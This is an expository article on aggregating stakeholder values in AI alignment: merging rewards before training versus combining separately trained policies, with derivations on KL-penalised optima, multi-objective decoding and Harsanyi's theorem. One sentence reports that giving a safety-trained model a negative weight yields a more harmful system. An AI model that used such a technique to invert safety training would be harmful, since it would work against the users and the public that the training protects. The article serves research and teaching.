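# Should AI systems aggregate stakeholder values before or after optimization?

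## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that serves several people needs a way to act when those people want different things. Its designers can combine everyone's values into one objective and then look for the behavior that best serves it. Or they can find the best behavior for each person separately and then combine the behaviors. The two orders can lead to the same behavior or to very different ones.

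Take an assistant that must give a single answer to a question affecting two stakeholders, that is, two people or groups whose values the system should serve. Three answers are possible:

| Answer | Worth to Stakeholder 1 | Worth to Stakeholder 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Merging before optimization, with equal weights, means averaging each row and choosing the row with the highest average, which is C. Each stakeholder gets 0.7. Merging after optimization starts from the two favorites, A for Stakeholder 1 and B for Stakeholder 2, and combines them, for instance by tossing a fair coin. Each stakeholder then has an even chance of 1 or 0, so each expects 0.5, less than C would give them. Economists would say the coin toss is not Pareto efficient, because another option is better for someone and worse for no one.

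In economics, *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) analyzes a similar example, in which a couple chooses among an Italian, an English and a Chinese restaurant. The partners rank the three in opposite orders, and the English restaurant is the second choice of both. If each partner's favorite counts as 1 and the least favorite as 0, and the partners have equal weight, the compromise is efficient whenever its two values add up to more than 1. C's two values in the table add up to 1.4. If C were worth only 0.4 to each stakeholder, the merged objective would rank it last, and both stakeholders would prefer the coin toss. The result also depends on the weights. With weight w on Stakeholder 1 and 1 − w on Stakeholder 2, the three averages become w, 1 − w and 0.7, so C wins as long as w is between 0.3 and 0.7.

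### Rewards, policies and training

Each number in the table is a reward, which measures how good an outcome is for one stakeholder. Economists call this a utility. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always answer C" is a policy, and so is "answer A or B with equal probability". Optimization is the search for the policy with the highest expected reward. For a language model, the situation is usually the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

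Nobody can write down a reward for every possible answer, so developers learn rewards from people's choices. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer. Last, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and it is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on text.

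A reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard against it produces answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference model, training maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the average, over the answers that π gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π₀'s. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β there means stronger optimization.) The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional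 to the reference model's probability times e^(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C a probability of one third each, and developers train it for Stakeholder 1 alone. With β = 1, training shifts the policy mildly, to 47 percent A, 35 percent C and 17 percent B. With β = 0.1, the policy answers A about 95 percent of the time and C just under 5 percent. As β approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100 percent.

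### Where merging can happen

Designers can combine stakeholders' values in at least six places between people's opinions and a system's answer. They can merge preference labels, rewards or rankings of policies. If they have already optimized a policy for each stakeholder, they can merge the policies' output probabilities or parameters, or pick one of the policies at random.

The earliest stage at which values can be aggregated is the labels. Ordinary RLHF pools many people's comparisons and fits one reward model to all of them. In the example, if each stakeholder marks the better of two answers, all three pairs split one to one. A reward model fitted to those labels gives A, B and C the same score, although C is well ahead on average reward, because the labels record which answer each stakeholder prefers but not how strongly. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine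 Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views in such ways moves designers' moral commitments elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than removing them.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the merging step explicit. One design asks a jury to rank the candidate answers and applies a voting rule to the rankings before any reward model exists. Another trains a model to predict how each individual would rate an answer, simulates the ratings of a representative sample of stakeholders, and combines those ratings into the reward for training. If it averages the ratings, this second design performs the calculation in the table.

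In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) ask how to turn individual policies into a collective one. Their method uses each stakeholder's reward to rank all possible policies, including those that are nobody's favorite, and then applies a voting rule to the rankings, rather than blending the stakeholders' finished policies. "Always answer C," for example, appears in both stakeholders' rankings. Despite the paper's title, on the question of before or after optimization, the method is much closer to merging rewards than to tossing a coin between favorite policies.

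Values can be merged late without being merged after optimization. The most radical design in Conitzer and colleagues' paper drops preference training. When a prompt arrives, the system generates many candidate answers, simulated evaluators rate all of them, and the user receives the winner of the simulated vote. Although the vote happens at the last possible moment, C can still win because every evaluator has rated every candidate. The same holds for some of the methods that Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) review in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They give each stakeholder a separate reward and distinguish fixing the trade-off before training from learning a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off, and letting stakeholders vote on the set afterward. That set would include "always C", since C is the best answer for every weighting between 0.3 and 0.7.

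Merging after optimization, in the strict sense, starts with a separate policy optimized for each stakeholder. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a system can run several models and combine their probabilities as it writes. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this family of methods language model arithmetic. Averaging the probabilities of whole answers gives an arithmetic mixture, which in the example is the coin toss again. A geometric mixture raises each probability to the power of its stakeholder's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to one. This mixture favors answers that neither policy makes very improbable, and with a KL penalty it can, under certain conditions, match the merged-reward policy exactly.

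Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Vamplew and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes one copy of a model for each objective, then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. This is appealing because it saves compute, since only one model has to run. But a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so whether the averaged model behaves like an average of the originals has to be tested. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports an encouraging result for value models, which help steer a language model toward high-reward text. Averaging the parameters of several value models gave nearly the same trade-offs between objectives as running them all and combining their predictions. This is some evidence for averaging the models that guide generation, but weaker evidence for averaging the policies themselves.

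The remaining option is to draw one policy at random and follow it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a naive version would fit a separate model for each individual and pick one at random when the system is in use. Economists call this a random dictatorship. It gives each whole answer the same probability as the arithmetic mixture does. Averaging probabilities word by word gives different results, because the system can then begin with Stakeholder 1's answer and finish with Stakeholder 2's.

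Merging before optimization has finer gradations too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoid robots to walk while trading off five features of their gait, among them energy use and arm swing. They compared merging the rewards with merging at three later points inside the training procedure:

- the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than expected;
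- the loss, the quantity that training minimizes;
- the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters.

In one simulator, merging rewards gave about three times the coverage of possible trade-offs, but increasing one feature disturbed the others more. In a second simulator, merging advantages gave better coverage. No merging point was best on every measure. Every run trained one policy on all the objectives together, and the objectives were properties of a walk, so the results are only indirect evidence about disagreements between people.

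AI companies already routinely combine separately trained models, though for another purpose. Lambert describes recent recipes in which a developer trains specialists in different domains, then merges them by combining their parameters or by training a single student model with all the specialists as its teachers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten specialists. But specialists in mathematics and coding mostly deal with different prompts, so their successful merger is weak evidence about whether two policies that give opposite answers to the same prompt can be merged.

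### Shared and private outcomes

Stakeholders' values often don't need to be merged. If Stakeholder 1 and Stakeholder 2 each ask the assistant in private, and neither cares what the other hears, it can answer A to one and B to the other, and both get 1. Halpern and colleagues survey methods for this kind of personalization, which usually estimate a user's reward from a few choices and adapt a shared model to it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this with parameter averaging. It keeps a library of models, each specialized for one reward, and fits the averaging weights to a single user's comparisons. This uses the same technique as merging after optimization, but it merges one stakeholder's own criteria.

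Other outcomes are shared. For example, a donated heart goes to one patient, and a hospital system needs one rule for allocating it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates a set of preference weights for each stakeholder, puts them on a common scale, and averages them into the objective for the allocation policy, so it aggregates values before optimization. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the difference between separable and shared outcomes with a dinner party that disagrees about where to eat. The party can split up and go to two restaurants, but a national government cannot easily do the equivalent when it adopts a system that affects all its citizens.

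An outcome that affects several people is still shared when each of them has a private agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that received every user's requests with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios had users competing for the same budget, calendar, booking or release deadline. When researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget, teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value if the agents could message each other and 7 percent if they could not, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Part of that gap comes from poor coordination, which better instructions can fix. In a clinic-scheduling task, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 70 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84. But even a well-coordinated team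 has to decide whose job gets the budget. If the designers have not decided how to weigh the users against each other, the agents will decide among themselves, or the first agent to act will determine the result.

### What separate optimization discards

For shared outcomes, the order matters because optimizing for one person discards most of the information about that person's values. Stakeholder 1's best policy is "always A", whether C is worth 0.99 or 0.01 to them. The same goes for Stakeholder 2 and B. Someone who receives only the two finished policies cannot know whether C is an excellent compromise or nearly worthless to both, so any rule for combining the policies has to treat those cases alike. Compared with choosing C, the coin toss leaves each stakeholder 0.2 worse off when C is worth 0.7 and almost 0.5 worse off when C is worth 0.99. But a rule that always chose C would leave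 both with almost nothing when C is worth 0.01. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same weakness in a much more general model, where drawing one person's ideal policy does badly when the option with the highest total welfare is a compromise unlike anybody's ideal.

The loss is gradual when a KL penalty limits the optimization. At β = 0.1, Stakeholder 1's policy still gives C a probability of nearly 5 percent and B almost none, and one could work back to the 0.7 from those proportions. At β = 0.01, the probability of C falls to about one in ten trillion, which is too small for a real training run to fit reliably. The amount of information that merging after optimization can recover therefore depends on how hard each policy was optimized and on whether the merging method uses the small probabilities.

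Merging values before optimization keeps the information about C, but stakeholders have to report it and may have reasons to misstate it. Suppose C is worth 0.4 to Stakeholder 1 and 0.7 to Stakeholder 2, and the system tosses a coin between A and B whenever the reported values of C add up to less than 1. If Stakeholder 1 reports honestly, they get C, worth 0.4, but by reporting 0.2 they lower the total to 0.9 and get the coin toss, worth 0.5. Börgers and Postl prove that when each party alone knows what the compromise is worth to them, no rule can both give everyone reason to report honestly and always choose efficiently. They also calculate how much efficiency is lost under the best rules that induce honesty, and the loss is surprisingly small.

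## When merging rewards and merging policies give the same behavior

A KL penalty preserves small probabilities that a method for combining trained policies can use. Under certain conditions, multiplying the stakeholders' policies gives exactly the policy that training on the merged reward would give, so it makes no difference whether merging happens before or after training. These conditions are easy to break, for instance by training without the penalty or by combining the policies one word at a time, which is how language models write.

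### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of answer y. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where both sums run over all possible answers. This is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, written out in full. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

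−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator is almost a policy. It assigns a positive number to each answer, but the numbers don't add up to one. Calling their total Z and dividing by it gives a proper policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π\*, the objective is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The second term contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its KL divergence from π\*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, gives this derivation in an appendix.

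The formula also works backward. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, so anyone who has the trained policy, the reference model and β can recover the reward of every answer, up to one constant added to all of them. In Stakeholder 1's policy, A is about 20 times as likely as C. The logarithm of that ratio is 3, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.3, how much more A is worth to Stakeholder 1 than C.

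### Multiplying policies adds the rewards

Suppose designers train one policy for each stakeholder, with the same reference model and the same β. Stakeholder 1 has weight w and Stakeholder 2 has weight 1 − w. The geometric mixture raises each policy to its weight and multiplies the results:

π₁^w · π₂^(1−w) ∝ π₀^w e^(w r₁/β) · π₀^(1−w) e^((1−w) r₂/β) = π₀ e^((w r₁ + (1−w) r₂)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out only constants that disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The two exponents on π₀ add up to one, so the reference model appears once, and the weighted rewards add up in the exponent. The right-hand side is therefore the formula for the best policy, with the weighted average of the two rewards in place of r. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same identity for any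 number of objectives.

With equal weights, a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the running example gives these policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward, Stakeholder 1 | Expected reward, Stakeholder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1's own | 95.3% | 0.004% | 4.7% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Stakeholder 2's own | 0.004% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Trained on merged reward | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
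| Geometric mixture | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lottery over policies | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.7% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both separate policies give C 4.7 percent, so the square root of the product of its two probabilities is also 4.7 percent. For A, the square root of 95.3 percent times 0.004 percent is only about 0.6 percent, and the same goes for B. After the three values are rescaled to sum to 100 percent, C has 79 percent. Training on the merged reward gives C the same share. A and B each have an average reward of 0.5 and get a weight of e^5, or about 148, while C gets e^7, or about 1,097, which is 79 percent of the sum.

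The lottery uses the same two policies but gives C a probability of only about 5 percent. Changing C's value also barely affects the lottery's behavior. If C were worth 0.4 to each stakeholder instead of 0.7, its probability in the geometric mixture would fall from 79 to 16 percent. In the lottery, it would fall from about 5 to 0.25 percent, and the system would still answer A or B nearly every time.

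The two mixtures differ more when the designers optimize harder. At β = 1, the geometric mixture gives C 38 percent and the lottery gives it 35 percent, so the choice between them hardly matters. The choice matters a great deal at β = 0.1, and even more as β shrinks further.

### Unequal training and small errors

If the designers use different values of β, the identity still holds, but the weights change. Suppose they train Stakeholder 1's policy with β = 0.05 and Stakeholder 2's with β = 0.1, and mix the two with equal weights. The exponent becomes 10r₁ + 5r₂, so Stakeholder 1 has two thirds of the influence. Stakeholder 1 now expects 0.81 and Stakeholder 2 expects 0.44. Doubling the scale of Stakeholder 1's rewards would have the same effect. If the policies start from different reference models, the result is the best policy relative to a geometric mixture of those models, which may not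 resemble any model the designers have tested.

The identity also assumes that training finds each optimum exactly, which real training does not. Shi and colleagues show that if the log-probability of every answer in every separate policy is within L of its ideal value, the loss from merging is at most 2e^K times L, where K is a limit on how far the policies are from the reference model. This guarantees a small loss only if the error in log-probability is small for every answer, including rare ones.

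A policy can be nearly optimal for its own stakeholder but still produce a poor compromise when merged, because training does little to correct errors in the probabilities of rare answers. Suppose both separate policies in the example give C a probability of about 0.5 percent instead of 4.7 percent, with the other probabilities scaled up to match. Each stakeholder's own training objective falls by only 0.003, so developers might easily miss the error. But C's share of the geometric mixture drops from 79 percent to 27 percent, and each stakeholder's expected reward from the mixture falls from 0.66 to 0.55.

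### Penalties that let answers disappear

With no penalty, each policy produces only its stakeholder's favorite answer. Stakeholder 1's policy gives B and C a probability of zero, and Stakeholder 2's gives A and C a probability of zero. Every product in the geometric mixture is then zero, so the products can't be rescaled to add up to one.

No other merging formula can get around this, because the two policies are the same whether C is a good compromise or a bad one. Shi and colleagues extend the point to penalties that don't become infinitely steep as an answer's probability approaches zero. The KL penalty does become infinitely steep, so the optimal policy never completely drops an answer that the reference model could give. By contrast, a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the squared relative difference from the reference model, allows the optimal policy to drop an answer. With that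 penalty and β = 0.1, Stakeholder 1's policy would be 75 percent A, 25 percent C and no B, whether B were worth 0.5 or minus 100 to Stakeholder 1, so someone merging the policies couldn't tell a tolerable answer from a disastrous one. For every penalty of this kind and every merging rule, Shi and colleagues prove that some set of rewards makes the merged policy fall short by an arbitrarily large amount.

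Several other penalties keep every answer's probability above zero, but they require different formulas for combining the policies. If developers reverse the KL divergence, for example, the correct mixture is closer to a harmonic mean than a geometric one. The geometric mixture is correct for the standard KL penalty because its logarithm turns products of probabilities into sums of rewards.

### Mixing one word at a time

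The derivation treats a whole answer as one action, a setting that reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit. *From r to Q* (2024) notes that the closed-form solution belongs to this setting. A language model computes probabilities only for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the obvious shortcut is to take the geometric mixture of those probabilities at each step.

Suppose answers A and B both start with the word X, while C starts with the word Y. The reference model still gives each complete answer a probability of one third, so it starts with X two thirds of the time. Each stakeholder's policy starts with X 95 percent of the time, stakeholder 1's because X leads to A and stakeholder 2's because X leads to B. Since the two policies give the first word the same probabilities, their geometric mixture does too, with 95 percent for X and 5 percent for Y. After X,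 one policy almost always continues to A and the other to B, so the mixture splits evenly between them. C's overall probability falls from 79 percent to 5 percent, and the result is again the lottery between A and B.

The stakeholders agree on X as the first word, but for incompatible reasons. Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers accounts for this, because neither A nor B has a high probability under both policies. The shortcut of multiplying probabilities one word at a time misses the disagreement, which appears only at the second word. It fails when an early word rules out the compromise, as X does here. If all three answers began with X, they would all still be possible at the second word, and C would get its 79 percent.

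### Adding up long-run values

The same problem arises when designers merge estimates of long-run value instead of probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the total reward someone can expect after taking a particular action now and then continuing in some specified way. Unlike a recommended action, Q-values show how much better one action is than another, but adding up everyone's Q-values still may not identify the best compromise.

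Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied a design of this kind in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built one agent out of several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends a central arbitrator its Q-value for every available action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. Whether this works depends on what the subagents assume about later steps.

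With Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each subagent calculates its values as if it will choose the next action itself. In the example without a penalty, X has a value of 1 for both stakeholders, because Stakeholder 1 would follow it with A and Stakeholder 2 would follow it with B. The average for X is therefore 1, against 0.7 for Y, so the arbitrator chooses X. But the system can give only one answer, and A and B each have an average reward of 0.5. The value of X should be 0.5, the maximum of those averages, but the calculation averages each stakeholder's maximum instead.

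Russell and Zimdars show that a different algorithm, Sarsa, leads to the best policy for the summed reward. Under Sarsa, each subagent learns from the action that the arbitrator actually takes next. If the arbitrator follows X with A a fraction q of the time, Stakeholder 1's value for X is q and Stakeholder 2's is 1 − q. These average 0.5 for any q, so the arbitrator correctly chooses Y. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. If every learner can observe the full situation and evaluates the arbitrator's next action, the weighted sum of their separate updates equals the update a single learner would make for the merged reward.

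Q-decomposition with Sarsa gives each stakeholder a separate learner, but it optimizes a merged objective rather than merging after optimization. The values that Stakeholder 1's learner arrives at depend on the arbitrator's actions, which depend on Stakeholder 2's rewards and the weights. If the weights change, both learners have to learn new values.

The mistake in the Q-learning version can leave everyone with nothing. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a system can achieve one learner's goal, achieve the other's, or wait, and achieving either goal ends the task. If each goal is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces its value by 10 percent, achieving a goal now has a total value of 1. Waiting has a value of 0.9 to each learner, for a total of 1.8, because each learner's value is calculated as if its own goal will be achieved at the next step. The system therefore waits, and since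 the calculation is the same at every step, it waits forever. Choosing between the two goals by coin toss would be better for both learners.

Laroche and colleagues also tested these assumptions in a simplified Pac-Man game, in which the player collects fruit while avoiding ghosts. Learners that planned as if they were in control got stuck when they gave enough weight to future rewards. Learners that assumed future moves would be random didn't get stuck, but were too cautious to collect fruit near the ghosts. Learners that predicted the arbitrator's next move scored well and coped with noise, although they are no longer guaranteed to converge when each learner sees only part of the game.

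### How large the error can get

A penalty that keeps policies from becoming too predictable limits this error without removing it. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained robots with a bonus for varied behavior, which works like a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. They prove that averaging the separate Q-values never underestimates an action's true value under the merged reward, but can overestimate it by an amount that depends on how much the separate policies diverge at later steps. Policies that always take the same action in a given state have infinite divergence unless they are identical, so the bound is not useful for them.

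Adding Q-values can work well when the goals are compatible. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle, then combined them. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy succeeded in three of ten attempts and the avoidance policy in none, while the combined policy succeeded every time. But the robot could do both tasks in the same movement, whereas an assistant cannot give both A and B.

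Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) found the exact correction in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*. They call the uncorrected average optimistic because it assumes both policies can get their best results at the same time. Their correction subtracts an amount that grows as the policies' later choices overlap less.

In the example with β = 0.1, each stakeholder's value for X, including the penalty, is 0.93, so the average is also 0.93, but the true value of X under the merged reward is 0.5. The correction depends on the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities for A after X, plus the same quantity for B. This sum is about 0.013, and it would be 1 if the policies agreed completely. Multiplying its logarithm by −β gives 0.43, the amount by which the average is too high. When this amount is subtracted, mixing step by step again gives C a probability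 of 79 percent.

Merging after optimization can be exact even for sequences of choices, but only if the designers know how much the policies will disagree after every possible next step. Hunt and colleagues train a network to estimate the correction for this disagreement. The correction depends on the stakeholders' weights and gets much harder to estimate with more than two policies. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirms that adding Q-values is exact for a single decision and that the possible error grows with the number of steps, and a language model's answer can involve hundreds of steps.

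### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues turned the identity into a practical method called multi-objective decoding. Developers fine-tune one model for each objective. For each prompt, the system runs all the models and combines their probabilities using weights the user chooses. The experiments use objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the mathematics is the same if each objective is a stakeholder's reward.

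The method's main advantage is that changing the weights requires no new training. Merging the rewards first means training a new policy for each set of weights, and there are infinitely many sets. However, the method takes more compute to run. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that it needs one model per objective and that the models must divide text into the same tokens. They propose training one model on many different weightings and stating the desired weights in the prompt. Their approach merges rewards before optimization and still lets users change the weights afterward.

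Multi-objective decoding starts from the geometric mixture of the separate policies over whole answers, which is exactly the optimal policy for the merged reward if the separate policies are optimal. Sampling from that mixture would require summing the products of the policies' probabilities over far too many possible answers. Shi and colleagues therefore look for the single answer with the highest product, which doesn't require the sum because dividing every product by the same total wouldn't change their ranking.

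This step is also exact, but it solves a slightly different problem. Among all answers with at least as much merged reward as the winner, the winner has the highest probability under the reference model. If another of these answers had a higher probability, its product would also be higher, and it would have won. In the running example, the winner is C, so the system would give C every time instead of 79 percent of the time.

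The search for that answer is approximate. The simplest version builds the answer one word at a time. For each possible next word, it raises each model's probability to that model's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the word with the highest product. In the example with X and Y, it picks X because both models give X 95 percent, so it then has to choose A or B and never finds C. The full algorithm can keep several partial answers as it goes. If it keeps two, both X and Y survive the first step, and C wins once the algorithm compares complete answers. With thousands of possible first words, though, it may discard the one that begins the best compromise. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working word by word may degrade performance, and that their analysis leaves out the errors neural networks make when they approximate a policy.

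Some uses of the method fall outside the identity. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues combine two models with 13 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Because their sizes differ, the three cannot all have started from the same reference model. The smaller model learned from example answers without any explicit reward, and they justify including it by assuming that such training implicitly optimizes a reward. Good results in cases like this are evidence about those particular models and do not follow from the proof.

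The identity also allows negative weights, as long as the weights add up to one. When Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for safety a negative weight, the combined system was more harmful than the other model alone. Others can therefore use a policy trained to serve someone's values to work against those values.

### Averaging parameters

Weight averaging, which merges the models' parameters and takes less compute, has no identity like the one for probabilities. Its usual justification is the hypothesis that some weighted average of the separate policies' parameters gives the best policy for the merged reward. Shi and colleagues prove that this hypothesis can fail under the standard KL penalty by constructing cases where no such average gives the best policy. Even when one does, its weights may not match the stakeholders' weights, so averaging two models' parameters equally may not give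 their stakeholders equal weight.

One of their examples uses attention layers, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word affects the processing of the others. An attention layer multiplies two sets of numbers computed from its parameters. Flipping the signs of both sets leaves the product unchanged, just as 3 × 2 and (−3) × (−2) both equal 6. Two models that differ only in this way behave identically, but averaging their parameters gives 0 × 0, and the layer stops working. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ so drastically, which may be part of why weight averaging often works reasonably well in experiments.

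Averaging parameters matches averaging log-probabilities in one case, when the models differ only in their last layer and that layer is linear. The averaged model then gives each next word exactly the probability that the geometric mixture would. Even then the match is word by word, so in the example with X and Y the averaged model would still give C only 5 percent.

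## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for one weighted sum

Merging rewards and tossing a coin between policies can produce very different behavior, so designers need a reason to choose one over the other. The best-known argument for adding up rewards comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that any group meeting three conditions must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. AI researchers still rely on this theorem. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it to justify training language models toward a population's average utility.

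### The three premises

Harsanyi's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. A policy that answers A or B with equal probability is a lottery, and "always C" is a lottery with only one possible outcome. The first premise is that each individual's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists four:

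- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the individual finds at least one of them no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.

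These axioms give the numbers in the running example an exact meaning. Stakeholder 1 likes A best and B least, so we can set A at 1 and B at 0. By continuity, Stakeholder 1 is indifferent between getting C for sure and a lottery that gives A with some probability and B otherwise. If that probability is 70 percent, C is worth 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone who obeys the axioms ranks every lottery by the expected value of such numbers. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

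The second premise is that society's preferences obey the same axioms. For an AI system, "society" stands for the ranking of policies that the designers want the system to follow. The third premise, Pareto indifference, is that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility W has the form

W = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights, and c is a constant that affects no comparison. None of the premises involves adding utilities across people, so the sum is a conclusion and not an assumption.

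### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the adding of people's utilities to a comparison between two lotteries. Suppose two people can each get a good outcome or a bad one. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the good outcome or neither does. In the second, it decides which of them gets it. Each person has a 50 percent chance of the good outcome in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the lotteries, and society must be too. If society's utility is zero when neither gets the good outcome, its utility when both do must equal the sum of its utilities when only the first person does and when only the second does. Society's utility therefore cannot include a bonus for people faring equally well.

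Hänni gives a short general proof, which is easiest to follow with a fourth answer, D, worth 0.4 to each stakeholder. Suppose the designers take 3 percentage points of probability from A and 3 from B, and give 2 to C and 4 to D. Each stakeholder loses 0.03 from their favorite answer and gains 0.014 from C and 0.016 from D, so neither cares about the change. By Pareto indifference, society can't care either, which means that

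3W(A) + 3W(B) = 2W(C) + 4W(D).

Every weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, with or without an added constant, satisfies this equation. Nothing else does, because the equation leaves three of the four numbers free, and a weighted sum with a constant also has three free numbers.

In the general case, each person's utilities form a list with one number per answer, and so do society's. If society's list were not a weighted sum of the individuals' lists plus a constant, it would contain a leftover part at right angles to all of their lists and to the constant list 1, 1, …, 1. We can start from a policy that gives every answer the same probability and shift it slightly in the direction of the leftover part. The probabilities still add up to one, because the shift is at right angles to the constant list. No individual's expected utility changes, because the shift is at right angles to their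 lists too. But society's expected utility rises in proportion to the squared length of the leftover part. Pareto indifference rules this out, so there can be no leftover part.

With only A, B and C, the theorem does not constrain society's utility function. No shift of probability among those three answers leaves both stakeholders indifferent, so one can write any utility function for society as a weighted sum of theirs, sometimes with negative weights. The theorem starts to constrain society's utility function when the number of possible answers exceeds the number of stakeholders by more than one, as it nearly always does for a language model.

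Even then, Pareto indifference doesn't rule out negative weights. Hänni points out that a society that tries to minimize total utility satisfies Pareto indifference. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) uses a stronger premise, that society prefers X to Y if someone finds X better and no one finds it worse. All the weights are then positive if no stakeholder's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, which is also the condition for the weights to be unique. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) keeps the weaker premise so that when everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, society can still prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

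### What other rules cost

Suppose the designers care only about whoever ends up worse off and maximize that person's expected utility. D scores 0.4 because both stakeholders get 0.4. A coin toss between A and B scores 0 because one of them always ends up with nothing. The system therefore chooses D, but each stakeholder expects 0.5 from the coin toss and so prefers it. The rule violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer an option when everyone expects to do better under it.

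The designers could instead calculate each stakeholder's expected utility first and then maximize the lower of the two. The coin toss now scores 0.5 and beats D, as both stakeholders want. But A and B each score 0, and independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. The rule therefore respects unanimous preferences but violates the expected-utility axioms for society. Some critics think fairness requires this violation.

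The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this reasoning to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that adding a term for equality to the AI's objective could lead it to choose something everyone opposes. Designers could patch the AI to pick any option that is best for everyone, but it would then violate the expected-utility axioms.

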